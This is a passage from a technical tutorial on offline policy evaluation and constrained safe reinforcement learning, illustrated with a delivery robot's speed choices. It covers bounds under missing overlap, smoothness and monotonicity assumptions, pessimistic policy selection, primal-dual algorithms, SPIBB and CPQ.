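$$C(\pi)=\underbrace{\sum_{(s,a):\,\pi_b(a\mid s)>0}p(s)\,\pi(a\mid s)\,c(s,a)}_{C_{\text{in}}}+\underbrace{\sum_{(s,a):\,\pi_b(a\mid s)=0}p(s)\,\pi(a\mid s)\,c(s,a)}_{C_{\text{out}}}.$$

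The log determines $C_{\text{in}}$, apart from sampling error. Let $u$ be the probability that the target policy takes an unsupported action. If every cost lies between 0 and $c_{\max}$, then $C_{\text{out}}$ lies between 0 and $u\,c_{\max}$, so

$$C_{\text{in}}\;\le\;C(\pi)\;\le\;C_{\text{in}}+u\,c_{\max}.$$

For "always fast", $C_{\text{in}}$ is $0.8\times0.02=0.016$ and $u$ is 0.2. An incident costs 1, so the policy's cost is between 0.016 and 0.216. This range contains the true value of 0.136, but it also contains the budget of 0.05, so we can't tell from the log whether the policy is acceptable.

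Both ends of the range can be computed from quantities in the earlier tests. The lower end is the unnormalized importance-weighted estimate, and the width is 1 minus the mean weight.

If the range is narrow enough, these bounds can show that a policy is within budget without any knowledge of the missing cost. Suppose the robot drove fast on clear streets and in 12 percent of crowded crossings. Even if every fast crowded crossing ended in an incident, the average cost would be $0.016+0.2\times(0.88\times0.05+0.12\times1)\approx0.049$, just within budget, though this doesn't settle whether anyone should accept such a policy.

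Statisticians often call these Manski bounds. *Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds* (Susmann, McClean and Díaz, 2025) traces the idea to independent work by James Robins in 1989 and Charles Manski in 1990. The original bounds also allowed for hidden causes, which makes them much wider. For the robot, they would use only the 400 crossings that were fast and let the other 600 have any outcome, so the cost of "always fast" would be between $0.4\times0.02=0.008$ and 0.608. When the original bounds compare a treatment with no treatment, they always include an effect of zero. The 2025 paper assumes no hidden causes, so its bounds can exclude zero if the group without overlap is small.

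They also let an analyst treat rare actions as missing. In the log with two fast crowded crossings, a single incident raised the estimate from 0.016 to 0.116. If the analyst sets aside every action with a propensity below 0.05, which includes driving fast on crowded streets, the range is again 0.016 to 0.216 and no longer depends on how those two crossings turned out. A higher threshold widens the range but reduces the sampling error. Susmann and colleagues calculate confidence intervals for a set of thresholds at once, so an analyst can report the narrowest interval and it will still be valid.

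Long runs make range-only bounds much less useful. In the earlier example with a discount factor of 0.9, 71 percent of the discounted occupancy came at or after the first unsupported crossing. The total discounted cost of "always fast" could therefore be from 0.06 to 7.2 incidents. If the designers know that speed doesn't affect which streets come next, the range narrows to between 0.16 and 2.16. The true value is 1.36.

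### Limiting how fast the cost can change

Range-only bounds ignore similar cases. If the log has many fast crossings of streets with one pedestrian, they probably say something about streets with two. Khan, Saveski and Ugander build on this idea in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*. They assume that the expected cost $c_a(x)$ of an action $a$ can't change too quickly with the context $x$:

$$|c_a(x)-c_a(x')|\le L\,d(x,x')\quad\text{for all contexts }x\text{ and }x'.$$

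Here $d$ measures the distance between contexts, and $L$ is the steepest slope allowed. A function that obeys this limit is called Lipschitz. The limit applies to average costs because two nearly identical crossings can end differently by chance.

To find the highest cost compatible with the log, the analyst fits a model $\hat c_a$ where the action has support and looks for the worst possible values $t_i$ elsewhere. This is a linear program, an optimization problem in which the objective and all constraints are linear:

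$$\begin{aligned}\max_{t_1,\dots,t_n}\quad&\frac1n\sum_{i:\,\pi_b(a\mid x_i)=0}\pi(a\mid x_i)\,t_i\\ \text{subject to}\quad&|t_i-t_j|\le L\,d(x_i,x_j)\ \text{ for all } i,j,\\ &t_i=\hat c_a(x_i)\ \text{ wherever } \pi_b(a\mid x_i)>0.\end{aligned}$$

Minimizing the same sum gives the lowest cost. The analyst repeats the calculation for each action and adds the results to the supported part.

Most linear programs have no simple formula for the answer, but this one does. Suppose context 1 has support and contexts 2 and 3 don't. The slope limit means that $t_3$ can be at most $\hat c_a(x_1)+L\,d(x_1,x_3)$. Going through context 2 instead gives a limit of $\hat c_a(x_1)+L\,d(x_1,x_2)+L\,d(x_2,x_3)$. By the triangle inequality, the detour is never shorter than the direct route, so its limit is never tighter. Constraints between two unsupported contexts are therefore redundant, and the highest possible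 value for each one is

$$t_i=\min\Big\{c_{\max},\ \min_{j:\,\pi_b(a\mid x_j)>0}\big[\hat c_a(x_j)+L\,d(x_i,x_j)\big]\Big\},$$

where $c_{\max}$ brings back the limit on the cost's range. The number of operations grows with the square of the number of cases, compared with the fifth power in the worst case for a general solver.

Khan and colleagues prove that the calculated bounds converge to the tightest ones that the slope limit allows. They assume that the limit is true, that the fitted model becomes accurate throughout the supported region, and that the data eventually fills that region. More data makes the ends of the range more precise, but a gap between them remains. Convergence is slow when the number of variables, $d$, is large. The mean squared error shrinks roughly like $n^{-2/(d+2)}$, and no method can do substantially better in general. Halving the typical error takes about 8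 times as much data with one variable and 128 times as much with five. Range-only bounds need only 4 times as much, because they don't require a model of the cost.

### Tests on yeast proteins and news articles

Khan and colleagues tested the bounds on real datasets with artificial gaps, so that they could check the answers. One dataset describes 1,299 yeast proteins by eight measurements, each scaled from 0 to 1. An action is a guess at which of four classes a protein belongs to, and the outcome is 1 if the guess is right. The target policy guessed with probabilities from a fitted model. The behavior policy used the same probabilities but set any below 0.05 to zero. The researchers drew 10,000 samples at each of several sizes and recorded how often the bounds contained the target policy's true value, with a tolerance of 0.01.

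| Steepest slope allowed | 1,000 cases | 5,000 cases | 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| $L=1$ | 41% | 0% | 0% |
| $L=2$ | 60% | 86% | 10% |
| $L=3$ | 65% | 90% | 97% |
| $L=5$ | 71% | 93% | 98% |
| No limit (range only) | 75% | 96% | 99% |

Even the range-only bounds, whose assumption is certainly true here, missed a quarter of the time with 1,000 cases. The bounds make no allowance for sampling error, so they need large samples. The collapse at $L=1$ and $L=2$ happened for a different reason. As the samples grew, the fitted model became steeper than the limit allowed, so the linear program had no solution, which the researchers counted as a miss. The lack of a solution is a useful sign that $L$ is too small, but it appears only if the function is too steep where the log has data.

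The researchers also compared their intervals with those of Ben-Michael and colleagues on a simplified version of the yeast data, and found that the latter were 43 to 58 percent wider. The wider intervals allow for error in the fitted model at every point simultaneously, which helps when choosing a policy by its worst case but is more than an analyst needs to evaluate one policy.

The other dataset records visits to Yahoo's front page in 2009, when the site chose its featured article at random. The researchers simulated a more selective logging policy that showed weaker articles only to users who seemed likely to click, which left 10,086 visits. They then evaluated policies that would show those articles to more users. The remaining data resembles a safety log because it lacks the cases where the logging policy expected poor results. A fitted model alone overestimated how often users would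 click, which corresponds to underestimating a cost.

Between 4.3 and 16.8 percent of the visits lacked overlap, depending on the policy. With $L=1$, the intervals were 74 to 92 percent narrower than the range-only ones, and at larger values of $L$ they consistently intersected the confidence interval from the randomized data. Khan and colleagues suggest finding how large $L$ can be before a requirement fails, rather than committing to one value. For example, one policy was sure to get clicks on at least 4.5 percent of visits if $L$ was at most 0.5.

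### How steep could the cost be?

To apply the same method to the robot, put crowding on a scale from 0 for a clear street to 1 for a crowded one. The log has fast crossings only at 0, where the incident rate is 0.02. At 1, the rate can be at most $0.02+L$, so the cost of "always fast" is at most

$$0.8\times0.02+0.2\times(0.02+L)=0.02+0.2L.$$

The policy is certain to meet the budget of 0.05 only if $L$ is at most 0.15.

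| Steepest slope allowed | Highest rate for a fast crowded crossing | Highest cost of "always fast" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.028 |
| 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.050 |
| 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.136 |
| 0.98 or more | 1.00 | 0.216 |

Slopes in the log can mislead an analyst who is judging whether 0.15 is generous. Slow crossings have an incident rate of 0.01 on clear streets and 0.05 on crowded ones, a slope of 0.04. The analyst might reason that speeding would have to make crowding almost four times as dangerous before the policy broke its budget, and approve it. But the slope for fast crossings is at least 0.58, more than fourteen times as steep, because their incident rate rises from 0.02 on clear streets to 0.60 on crowded ones. Using 0.04 as the limit gives an upper bound of 0.028, the same as the additive model's estimate.

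*A Sensitivity Approach to Causal Inference Under Limited Overlap* (Ma, Huang and Namkoong, 2025) formalizes this kind of comparison. It raises $L$ until a finding no longer holds, then compares that value with the slopes of a model fitted where there is overlap. Because noise can make the steepest slope misleading, it uses a high percentile of the slopes instead. In its simulated example, the 80th percentile corresponded to an $L$ of about 5 and the 95th to about 14, and only the larger value gave reliable coverage.

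Pfister and Bühlmann explicitly state the underlying assumption that, in every direction, the function is no steeper outside the support than inside it. This may be reasonable for a process that works the same way everywhere. For the robot, it would limit the effect of crowding to the 0.04 seen at low speed. Khan and colleagues caution that slopes in the log give only a lower limit on $L$, because the cost may be much less smooth where there is no data.

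The yeast experiment's warning sign wouldn't appear here either. All the robot's fast crossings happened at the same level of crowding, so the log is compatible with any slope, including zero.

Smoothness is especially doubtful for collisions because they often depend on a threshold. Suppose the robot brakes at 2 m/s² and has an incident whenever someone steps out closer than its stopping distance, $v^2/(2\times2)$. That distance is 0.25 meters for a slow crossing at 1 m/s and 4 meters for a fast one at 4 m/s. Few people step out within 0.25 meters, even in a crowd, so the risk in slow crossings increases only gently with crowding. In fast crossings, the risk may jump once people are often within 4 meters. If the rate rose from 0.02 to 0.60 between crowding levels of 0.5 and 0.6, $L$ would have to be 5.8. The upper bound would then reach 1 at a distance of 0.17 from the nearest logged crossing,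 and beyond that the smoothness assumption would add nothing to the range-only bound.

The measure of distance also affects the result. Scoring crowding from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1 would divide every slope by ten, so a value of $L$ means little without its units. With many variables, most contexts are far apart and the bounds become loose.

### When the conclusion depends on the slope

*Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations* (Koo, Stuart and colleagues, 2026) adds confidence intervals to bounds of this kind, for policies that shift continuous quantities up or down. In the main simulations, these intervals contained the true effect at least 95 percent of the time. Intervals from a standard method that relied on a fitted model's extrapolation contained it between 59 and 97 percent of the time, with no steady improvement in larger samples. With trimming,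 average coverage of the original effect fell from 37 percent with 500 cases to 5 percent with 5,000, because the intervals narrowed around a different effect.

Coverage in these simulations was surprisingly high, at 93 percent, even when $L$ was only a quarter of the slope that the simulated world required. But the true function in a simulation may be far from the worst case, whereas the robot's true cost is exactly at the upper bound for $L=0.58$. A quarter of that slope gives an upper bound of 0.049, so the analyst would approve a policy with a true cost of 0.136.

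Koo and colleagues also studied pesticide exposure and high blood pressure among 259 women in California's Salinas Valley. Exposures to several kinds of pesticide rose and fell together, so reducing one kind alone produced combinations that rarely occurred in the data. When the researchers simulated a 20 percent cut in neonicotinoids, a class of insecticides, nearly half the resulting cases fell outside the region with adequate data. The standard method showed lower risk for every reduction of 8 percent or more. With $L$ set to 0.15, close to the slopes seen in the data, the new intervals included the possibility of no effect for every reduction of 12 percent or more, so the finding for these larger cuts had depended on extrapolation. When the researchers reduced all seven kinds of pesticide together, at least 97 percent of cases stayed inside the region and the two methods agreed.

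The researchers note that whether a given $L$ is large enough is "generally unverifiable". Sensitivity analysis is still useful because it replaces a hidden assumption with an explicit question. For the robot, the question is whether crowding could raise the incident rate of a fast crossing by more than 15 percentage points. An engineer may well have a view on that, even though it can't be determined from the log.

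### Monotonicity, parametric models and physics

Monotonicity is the assumption that the cost never falls as some quantity rises. It is often easier to defend than a limit on slope. If neither more speed nor more crowding ever makes a crossing safer, a fast crowded crossing is at least as risky as a slow crowded one, so its rate is at least 0.05. This raises the lower bound for "always fast" from 0.016 to $0.016+0.2\times0.05=0.026$. The upper bound is still 0.216, because the log has no crossing at least as fast and at least as crowded as a fast crowded one.

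The actions missing from a log are usually the most dangerous ones, which limits what monotonicity can establish about safety. It can show that a missing action is too costly, but it can give an upper bound on the cost only if the log contains something worse. For example, logged fast crossings of packed streets would give an upper bound on the cost of fast crossings of moderately crowded ones. Even then, the monotonicity assumption could be wrong, as with the parade whose crowd stood behind barriers. Adding a slope limit can tighten the bounds, but Khan and colleagues show that the simple formula then no longer applies. Constraints between unsupported contexts can matter, so an analyst has to solve the full linear program.

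Parametric models give a single number instead of a range. Ben-Michael and colleagues work through a case like the robot's, with two yes-or-no characteristics and an action that the log lacks when both are present. If their effects simply add, the missing value follows from the other three, which is how the robot's additive model arrived at 0.06. Other formulas fit the logged rates just as well:

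| How speed and crowding combine | Rate for a fast crowded crossing | Cost of "always fast" |
|---|---|---|
| Their effects add | 0.060 | 0.028 |
| Each multiplies the odds of an incident | 0.096 | 0.035 |
| Each multiplies the incident rate | 0.100 | 0.036 |

All three models wrongly predict that the policy meets the budget. They all leave out any extra danger from combining speed with crowds, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Adding this extra danger, $\theta$, to the additive model makes the policy's cost $0.028+0.2\,\theta$, which meets the budget only if $\theta$ is at most 0.11, and the true value is 0.54.

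Ben-Michael and colleagues used data from 1,891 court cases in Dane County, along with restrictions on the outcome model, to look for recommendation rules that would do at least as well as the existing one under every model the restrictions allowed. Their method could safely classify more people as low risk when they gave new violent crimes a low enough cost, but it kept the existing rule when that cost was high.

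Physical knowledge can do more than any of these assumptions because it can make logged data informative about an unlogged action. Pfister and Bühlmann give the example of measuring gravity in a laboratory and using it to predict the energy needed to launch a rocket. In the braking example, the robot's sensors could record how close people step out during slow crossings. If someone steps out within 4 meters in 60 percent of crowded crossings, a robot that needs 4 meters to stop would have an incident rate of about 0.60. The correct rate can therefore be calculated from a log that contains no fast crowded crossings.

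This calculation also depends on assumptions. People may keep a greater distance from a fast robot, and worn or overheated brakes would lengthen the stopping distance. But engineers can measure the brakes on an empty test track, while they can't test a slope limit for fast crossings in crowds this way.

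## What does pessimism guarantee when a cost limit must be met?

The log leaves the cost of "always fast" anywhere between 0.016 and 0.216, and the robot's designers still have to decide whether to deploy it. Pessimism means acting on the unfavorable end of such a range, which is the lower end for a reward and the upper end for a cost. Let $\hat R(\pi)$ and $\hat C(\pi)$ be estimates of a policy's total reward and cost, and let $\Delta_R(\pi)$ and $\Delta_C(\pi)$ be margins for how wrong they could be. A pessimistic algorithm chooses

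$$\hat\pi=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \big\{\hat R(\pi)-\Delta_R(\pi)\big\}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat C(\pi)+\Delta_C(\pi)\le b.$$

A formula gives the robot's reward, and the only unknown cost is that of crossing fast when it's crowded. This cost can't exceed 1, so the pessimistic estimate is 1.

| Policy | Reward | Cost by additive model | Upper bound on cost | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always slow | 1.0 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
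| Fast only when clear | 1.8 | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.026 |
| Fast only when crowded | 1.2 | 0.020 | 0.208 | 0.128 |
| Always fast | 2.0 | 0.028 | 0.216 | 0.136 |

All four policies meet the cost limit of 0.05 under the additive model, so the algorithm would choose "always fast". The upper bounds rule out both policies that speed through crowds, which leaves "fast only when clear" as the best choice, with a reward of 1.8 and a cost of 0.026.

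This rule is less cautious if the robot can choose its speed at random. "Fast only when clear" leaves almost half the budget unused. The earlier policy that also drives fast in 12 percent of crowded crossings stays just within budget even in the worst case and earns 1.824, so a pessimistic algorithm would choose it. A limit on average cost allows this kind of risk-taking, and designers who object to it have to forbid unlogged actions outright.

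### Why poorly covered policies stop mattering

Jin, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Policy learning "without" overlap*, analyze pessimism for single decisions with a reward and no cost limit. They start with a greedy algorithm, which picks the policy with the highest estimated reward. If $\pi^*$ is the best policy, the greedy choice $\hat\pi$ loses

$$R(\pi^*)-R(\hat\pi)=\underbrace{R(\pi^*)-\hat R(\pi^*)}_{\text{error for the best policy}}+\underbrace{\hat R(\pi^*)-\hat R(\hat\pi)}_{\text{at most }0}+\underbrace{\hat R(\hat\pi)-R(\hat\pi)}_{\text{error for the chosen policy}}.$$

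The last term reflects the optimizer's curse, so guarantees for greedy algorithms need accurate estimates for every policy the algorithm might choose. This requires the logged data to overlap with all of those policies.

Pessimism removes that term. Suppose the margins are valid for all policies at once, so that $|\hat R(\pi)-R(\pi)|\le\Delta_R(\pi)$ for every $\pi$. Then

$$R(\hat\pi)\;\ge\;\hat R(\hat\pi)-\Delta_R(\hat\pi)\;\ge\;\hat R(\pi^*)-\Delta_R(\pi^*)\;\ge\;R(\pi^*)-2\Delta_R(\pi^*).$$

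The first and last steps use the margins. The middle step holds because the algorithm chose $\hat\pi$ to maximize the lower bound. The loss is therefore at most twice the margin of the best policy, however badly the log covers the other policies.

Suppose one policy has a true reward of 1.8 and a margin of 0.05, and another has a true reward of 1.5 and a margin of 0.5. The second policy's estimate could be as high as 2.0, in which case a greedy algorithm would choose it and lose 0.3. The pessimistic algorithm always chooses the first policy, because the first policy's lower bound is at least 1.7 and the second's is at most 1.5.

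Jin and colleagues calculate margins from the old controller's action probabilities. For a policy that takes action $\pi(s)$ in context $s$, each margin is a multiple of the largest of three similar quantities, of which the simplest is

$$\frac1n\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{\pi_b(\pi(s_i)\mid s_i)}}.$$

For "fast only when clear", this is $\sqrt{800\times2+200\times1}/1000\approx0.042$. If the old controller had driven fast on 1 percent of crowded streets, the result for "always fast" would be 0.147. Under the controller's actual code, the probability of driving fast on a crowded street is zero, and Jin and colleagues set the estimated reward of a policy that takes such an action to minus infinity. For a cost, the corresponding value is plus infinity, or the largest possible cost if there is one.

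With these margins, the loss shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n\,p^*}$, where $p^*$ is the old controller's lowest probability of taking any action the best policy would take. Earlier guarantees for greedy methods used its lowest probability of taking any action. That probability is 0 for the robot, so those guarantees don't limit the loss, whereas $p^*$ is 0.5 for "fast only when clear". The result also holds for logs from a controller that was still learning, however quickly its probabilities of taking inferior actions fall. This is useful for safety logs because a controller that learns from accidents will stop taking the actions that caused them.

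The proof requires the old policy's true action probabilities. Designers can read these from the robot's code, but they would have to estimate them for a human driver. If a fitted model wrongly gives fast crowded crossings a positive probability, the margin for "always fast" becomes finite.

### From valid bounds to a safe choice

The safety guarantee takes one line. If every policy's true cost is at or below its upper bound, then

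$$C(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\hat C(\hat\pi)+\Delta_C(\hat\pi)\;\le\;b.$$

A pessimistic method chooses a policy only if the upper bound on the policy's cost is within budget. If the bounds hold with 95 percent probability, the chosen policy is within budget with at least 95 percent probability. This guarantee doesn't depend on what the log covers, but poor coverage raises the upper bounds, and in the worst case no policy qualifies.

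The bounds must hold for all policies at once because the algorithm uses them to choose a policy. Suppose it compares 20 policies, each with a separate 95 percent bound. If the errors are independent, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one bound fails, and selection favors the policies whose bounds are too low.

The two arguments can be combined. Take any comparison policy $\pi$ that has enough room in the budget, meaning $C(\pi)+2\Delta_C(\pi)\le b$. Its upper bound is then also within budget, so the algorithm could have chosen it, and the earlier chain of inequalities gives

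$$R(\hat\pi)\ge R(\pi)-2\Delta_R(\pi).$$

With a cost limit, a good policy must therefore be well covered by the logged data and also have a true cost far enough below the limit that the upper bound on its cost stays within the limit.

The amount of data needed to show that a policy meets the budget depends on how one calculates the margins. "Fast only when clear" is 0.024 below the budget. If we treat the share of crowded streets as known, a standard normal approximation that allows for comparing four policies gives an upper bound of about 0.040 with the existing 1,000 crossings, which is within the budget. With the constants in Jin and colleagues' theorem, reducing the margin to 0.024 would take about 27 million crossings. The theorem holds for any distribution of outcomes and any class of policies with limited complexity, so its margins are very wide. In practice, Jin and colleagues choose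 the size of the penalty by cross-validation, and a smaller penalty chosen this way no longer has the theorem's guarantee.

### Covering one policy or all of them

For tasks with many steps, theorists usually measure overlap with a coverage coefficient, also called concentrability,

$$\kappa(\pi)=\max_{s,a}\frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{d^{D}(s,a)},$$

where $d^{D}$ is the distribution of state-action pairs in the data. It is infinite if the policy visits a pair that the data can't contain. For the robot, $\kappa$ is 2 for "fast only when clear" and infinite for "always fast". A guarantee that needs $\kappa$ to be finite for all candidate policies is of little use here, but one that needs it only for the best permitted policy may still apply.

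Coverage of a single policy is harder to rely on when there is a cost limit. Many constrained algorithms put an adjustable weight on cost, like the one Wu and colleagues describe. The algorithm in Hong, Li and Tewari's *A Primal-Dual-Critic Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) goes through a long series of policies, and in each round the weight depends on whether the current policy's cost is above or below the limit. The algorithm therefore needs an accurate cost estimate for every policy in the series, including bad ones, so Hong, Li and Tewari assume that the log covers all candidate policies. They expect that relaxing this assumption will probably require pessimistic cost estimates.

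Their guarantee also has three other conditions:

- The critic's family of functions must contain the true value function of every candidate policy, for reward and for cost.
- Another family must contain the occupancy ratio of the best permitted policy.
- Some policy must be below the limit by a known amount. This requirement is called Slater's condition.

If we express costs as a discounted average per step and call the slack in Slater's condition $\varphi$, the number of logged steps needed to get within $\epsilon$ of both the best reward and the cost limit grows like

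$$\frac{\kappa_2^2\,\log N}{(1-\gamma)^2\,\varphi^2\,\epsilon^2}.$$

Here $\kappa_2$ bounds the root-mean-square occupancy ratio, which is less demanding than bounding the maximum ratio, and $N$ depends on the number of functions and policies under consideration. Halving either the permitted error or the slack requires four times as much data. Raising the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.99 requires 100 times as much.

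*A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs* (Hong and Tewari, 2024) requires the data to cover only one optimal policy, but assumes that rewards, constraint signals and transition probabilities are all linear in $d$ known features. The algorithm searches among occupancies that it can produce by reweighting the logged steps, with no weight above a known ceiling. It checks the cost limit on the reweighted log, so it never has to estimate the cost of an intermediate policy that the data don't cover. The data requirement has the same form as before, with $\kappa^2d^3$ in place of $\kappa_2^2$ and different logarithmic terms.

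As written, their coverage condition limits the occupancy ratio only at pairs that the data can contain. "Always fast" would pass with a ratio of 2, because fast crowded crossings would not count. But the proof rewrites the optimal policy's average features as a weighted average over the data, which is valid only if the policy never leaves the data's support. A safety check should therefore require this as well as the limit on the ratio.

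*Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* (Ko, Tewari and Hong, 2025) drops the linearity assumption and still needs coverage of only one optimal policy. The data requirement again grows with $\kappa^2/\epsilon^2$. However, the method requires a family of functions that can represent the value of every candidate policy. The paper shows that it isn't enough for the families to contain the best policy, its occupancy and the optimal value functions, because the equations can still have a false solution that corresponds to a worse policy. In a five-state example for a simpler version of the method, the policy from the false solution earns 5/8, while the best policy earns 1.

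| Result | Policies the log must cover | What the models must represent |
|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | All candidates | Values of all candidates and the best policy's occupancy ratio |
| Hong and Tewari | One optimal policy | Rewards, constraints and transitions that are linear in known features |
| Ko and colleagues | One optimal policy | Values of all candidates and the best policy's occupancy ratio |

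In all three papers, the learner knows the cost function and has to learn only the transitions. The guarantees therefore apply directly to a written rule such as a speed limit. With a learned cost model, they would guarantee only that the policy meets the limit on the model's cost, as "always fast" does under the additive model. To extend the guarantee to the true cost, designers can use a cost model $\bar c$ that is never below it. Occupancies can't be negative, so a policy that meets the limit on $\bar c$ also meets it on the true cost. Setting $\bar c$ to 1 at every unlogged pair ensures that $\bar c$ is not too low at those pairs, but the occupancies are uncertain too, because the log doesn't show where an unlogged action leads. A fully pessimistic estimate must therefore use the largest cost at every later step as well. With a discount factor of 0.9, that raises the value of an unlogged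 action from 1 to 10.

### Aiming below the limit

The guarantees so far allow the policy to exceed the cost limit by $\epsilon$. To remove this excess, designers can give the algorithm a stricter limit. If the true limit is 0.05 and $\epsilon$ is at most 0.005, giving the algorithm a limit of 0.045 guarantees a cost of at most 0.05.

A stricter target reduces reward, but Slater's condition limits the loss. Suppose the best policy $\pi^*$ has a cost of at most $b$ and a safer policy $\pi_{\text{safe}}$ has a cost of at most $b-\varphi$. Use the safer policy in a fraction $\zeta$ of runs and the best one in the rest. The average cost is then at most

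$$(1-\zeta)\,b+\zeta\,(b-\varphi)=b-\zeta\varphi.$$

To lower the target by $\eta$, set $\zeta=\eta/\varphi$. The lost reward is at most $(\eta/\varphi)\big(R(\pi^*)-R(\pi_{\text{safe}})\big)$, which is small if $\eta$ is small compared with the slack $\varphi$.

Hong and colleagues use this argument, with a target lowered in proportion to $\varphi\epsilon$, to prove that their policy meets the limit exactly. The amount of data needed grows at the same rate as before, but their family of occupancy ratios must also contain the ratio of a policy that is optimal under a considerably stricter limit. Hong and Tewari need the log to cover a second policy of this kind. Coverage of the best policy is enough to come close to the limit, but their proof that a policy stays within it also needs data on a safer alternative.

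"Exactly" refers to an average over many runs. All three algorithms return a mixture, which draws one of the policies from training at random and follows it for a whole run. A mixture that uses "fast only when clear" in four out of five runs and "always fast" in the rest has an average cost of $0.8\times0.026+0.2\times0.136=0.048$. This average meets the budget, although "always fast" has nearly three times the permitted cost.

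### Keeping the old behavior where data are thin

Another cautious method is to keep the behavior policy wherever the log has too little data to justify a change. Romain Laroche, Paul Trichelair and Rémi Tachet des Combes introduced this method in 2019 as safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB). In each state, any action that appears in the log fewer times than a minimum count set by the designer keeps its probability under the behavior policy. The remaining probability goes to the action with the highest estimated value among those that meet the minimum. With high probability, the new policy's return is at least as high as the behavior policy's, apart from a possible shortfall that shrinks as one over the square root of the minimum count.

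SPIBB was designed for reward, but the same idea is useful for cost. For a single decision, the two policies take every thinly logged action equally often, so the unknown costs of those actions cancel:

$$C(\pi)-C(\pi_b)=\sum_{(s,a)\ \text{well logged}}p(s)\,\big(\pi(a\mid s)-\pi_b(a\mid s)\big)\,c(s,a).$$

With a minimum count of 50, the robot may change its behavior only on clear streets. Driving fast on all of them instead of half raises the cost by $0.8\times0.5\times(0.02-0.01)=0.004$. We can calculate the old controller's cost without a model, because its 1,000 crossings had 22 incidents, a rate of 0.022. The new cost is therefore 0.026, as before.

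The method preserves the old policy's risky behavior along with its safe behavior. If the old controller drove fast on 1 percent of crowded streets, the new one will do the same, and we can calculate the increase of 0.004 without knowing how dangerous that is. Laroche and colleagues also describe a version in which a rarely logged action may become less common but not more common. However, if the old controller already exceeded the cost limit, a new policy that is about as safe will exceed it too.

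Over longer runs, the costs no longer cancel exactly, because the new policy may visit states with rarely logged actions more often than the old one did. The counts also have to distinguish between states that differ in ways that affect safety. If they ignore brake temperature, the robot's hundreds of fast clear crossings seem to justify making ten in a row.

### Where the guarantees fail

Every guarantee above assumes valid margins, which are hardest to get for actions missing from the log. A common substitute is the disagreement among several models, but if all the models are additive, that disagreement is zero for a fast crowded crossing. With a margin of zero there, the nominally pessimistic algorithm still chooses "always fast".

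A formal measure of coverage can fail for the same reason. Hong and Tewari also give a version of their result that requires coverage of average features instead of state-action pairs. The robot's additive model has three features, a constant 1 and one indicator each for fast and crowded. Those of a fast crowded crossing are a combination of logged ones:

$$(1,1,1)=(1,1,0)+(1,0,1)-(1,0,0).$$

By this measure, the log covers "always fast". Weights of 2.5 on fast clear crossings, 1 on slow crowded ones and $-0.5$ on slow clear ones reproduce the policy's average features. The weighted cost is $(2.5\times8+1\times10-0.5\times4)/1000=0.028$, which matches the additive model's estimate. This calculation is correct if the cost is linear in these features. If the designers add a fourth feature for speeding through a crowd, no weighting of the log can match the policy's average, so the coverage condition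 correctly fails. The reliability of the condition therefore depends on the choice of features.

Pessimism also works only if the log covers at least one safe policy, and logs of dangerous behavior may not. Suppose the old controller had always driven fast on crowded streets. The log would then show an incident rate of 0.60 for fast crowded crossings and contain no slow ones. Pessimism would give a slow crowded crossing a cost of 1. Under these estimates, no policy would meet the budget, although "fast only when clear" has a true cost of 0.026. An algorithm that fell back on the policy with the lowest upper bound would keep speeding through crowds, because 0.60 is lower than 1. Here the designers need outside knowledge, such as a physical reason why slowing down reduces the risk, or a careful trial at low speed.

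### Does pessimism block useful improvements?

The main objection to pessimism is that unfamiliar actions are often harmless. In the previous section's mild world, where the additive model is right, "always fast" has a safety cost of 0.028 and earns a reward of 2. A pessimistic learner would still reject it and accept a reward of 1.8, losing a tenth of the available reward to avoid a nonexistent danger.

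Methods built to stay within the data can also give up far more reward than that in experiments. Ko and colleagues tested their algorithm on eight simulated control tasks, and it was the only method they compared that met the cost limit on all eight. But it earned only 0.03 and 0.00 on the two tasks with a four-legged robot, on a scale where 1 is roughly the best reward in the data. A robot that barely moves will rarely break a speed limit or leave a safe area. The results don't show whether caution or poor optimization caused the low rewards, since the algorithm also has to solve a difficult numerical problem.

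The theoretical reply is that the log often doesn't contain enough information to do better. Jin and colleagues prove a lower bound that matches their guarantee, so no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case with the same data. For example, the robot's mild and harsh worlds produce identical logs, so no algorithm can tell them apart from the log alone.

Pessimism also allows improvement on the old behavior. The robot's old controller earned 1.4 on average, so "fast only when clear" raises the reward by 29 percent using only actions in the log. Jin and colleagues prove more generally that the policy their algorithm learns does at least as well as every policy in its class, minus a penalty that depends on how well the log covers the policy being compared. If the best policy is poorly covered, a slightly worse one with good coverage can still guarantee a good result.

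This reply is persuasive when the designers have only the log. A team that also understands the system may do better than the worst-case bound, and the earlier braking calculation would give the right answer in both worlds. If the missing rate were 0.06, such knowledge or a small supervised trial would be worth 0.2 in reward per crossing.

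## How well do offline safe learning algorithms keep to the limit?

The guarantees for pessimism need an upper bound on cost that holds for every policy the algorithm might choose. Nobody can calculate a useful one for a neural network trained on hospital records, so practical algorithms rely on substitutes. Some raise the estimated cost of unfamiliar actions, some limit how often a policy may visit unfamiliar situations, and some learn which states a policy can still get out of safely. These substitutes have to be judged by experiment, and almost all the evidence comes from simulators.

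### Raising the cost of unfamiliar actions

Xu and colleagues published an early design, Constraints Penalized Q-learning (CPQ), in 2021. They first describe a problem with the obvious approach of limiting both a policy's estimated cost and its distance from the behavior policy. If half the logged behavior was unsafe, a policy close to it may be unsafe too, so the two limits can conflict. Deleting the unsafe half resolves the conflict but also discards its high-reward steps.

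CPQ treats unfamiliar actions as if they were unsafe. Xu and colleagues first train a conditional variational autoencoder, a generative model that compresses each logged action into a short code, given the state, and reconstructs the action from the code. Training pulls the codes of logged actions toward a standard normal distribution. If the code of a new action is far from that distribution, the algorithm flags the action as unfamiliar. The cost critic then minimizes

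$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{log}}\Big[\big(Q_c(s,a)-\text{target}\big)^2\Big]-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\text{log},\,a\sim\nu}\big[Q_c(s,a)\big],$$

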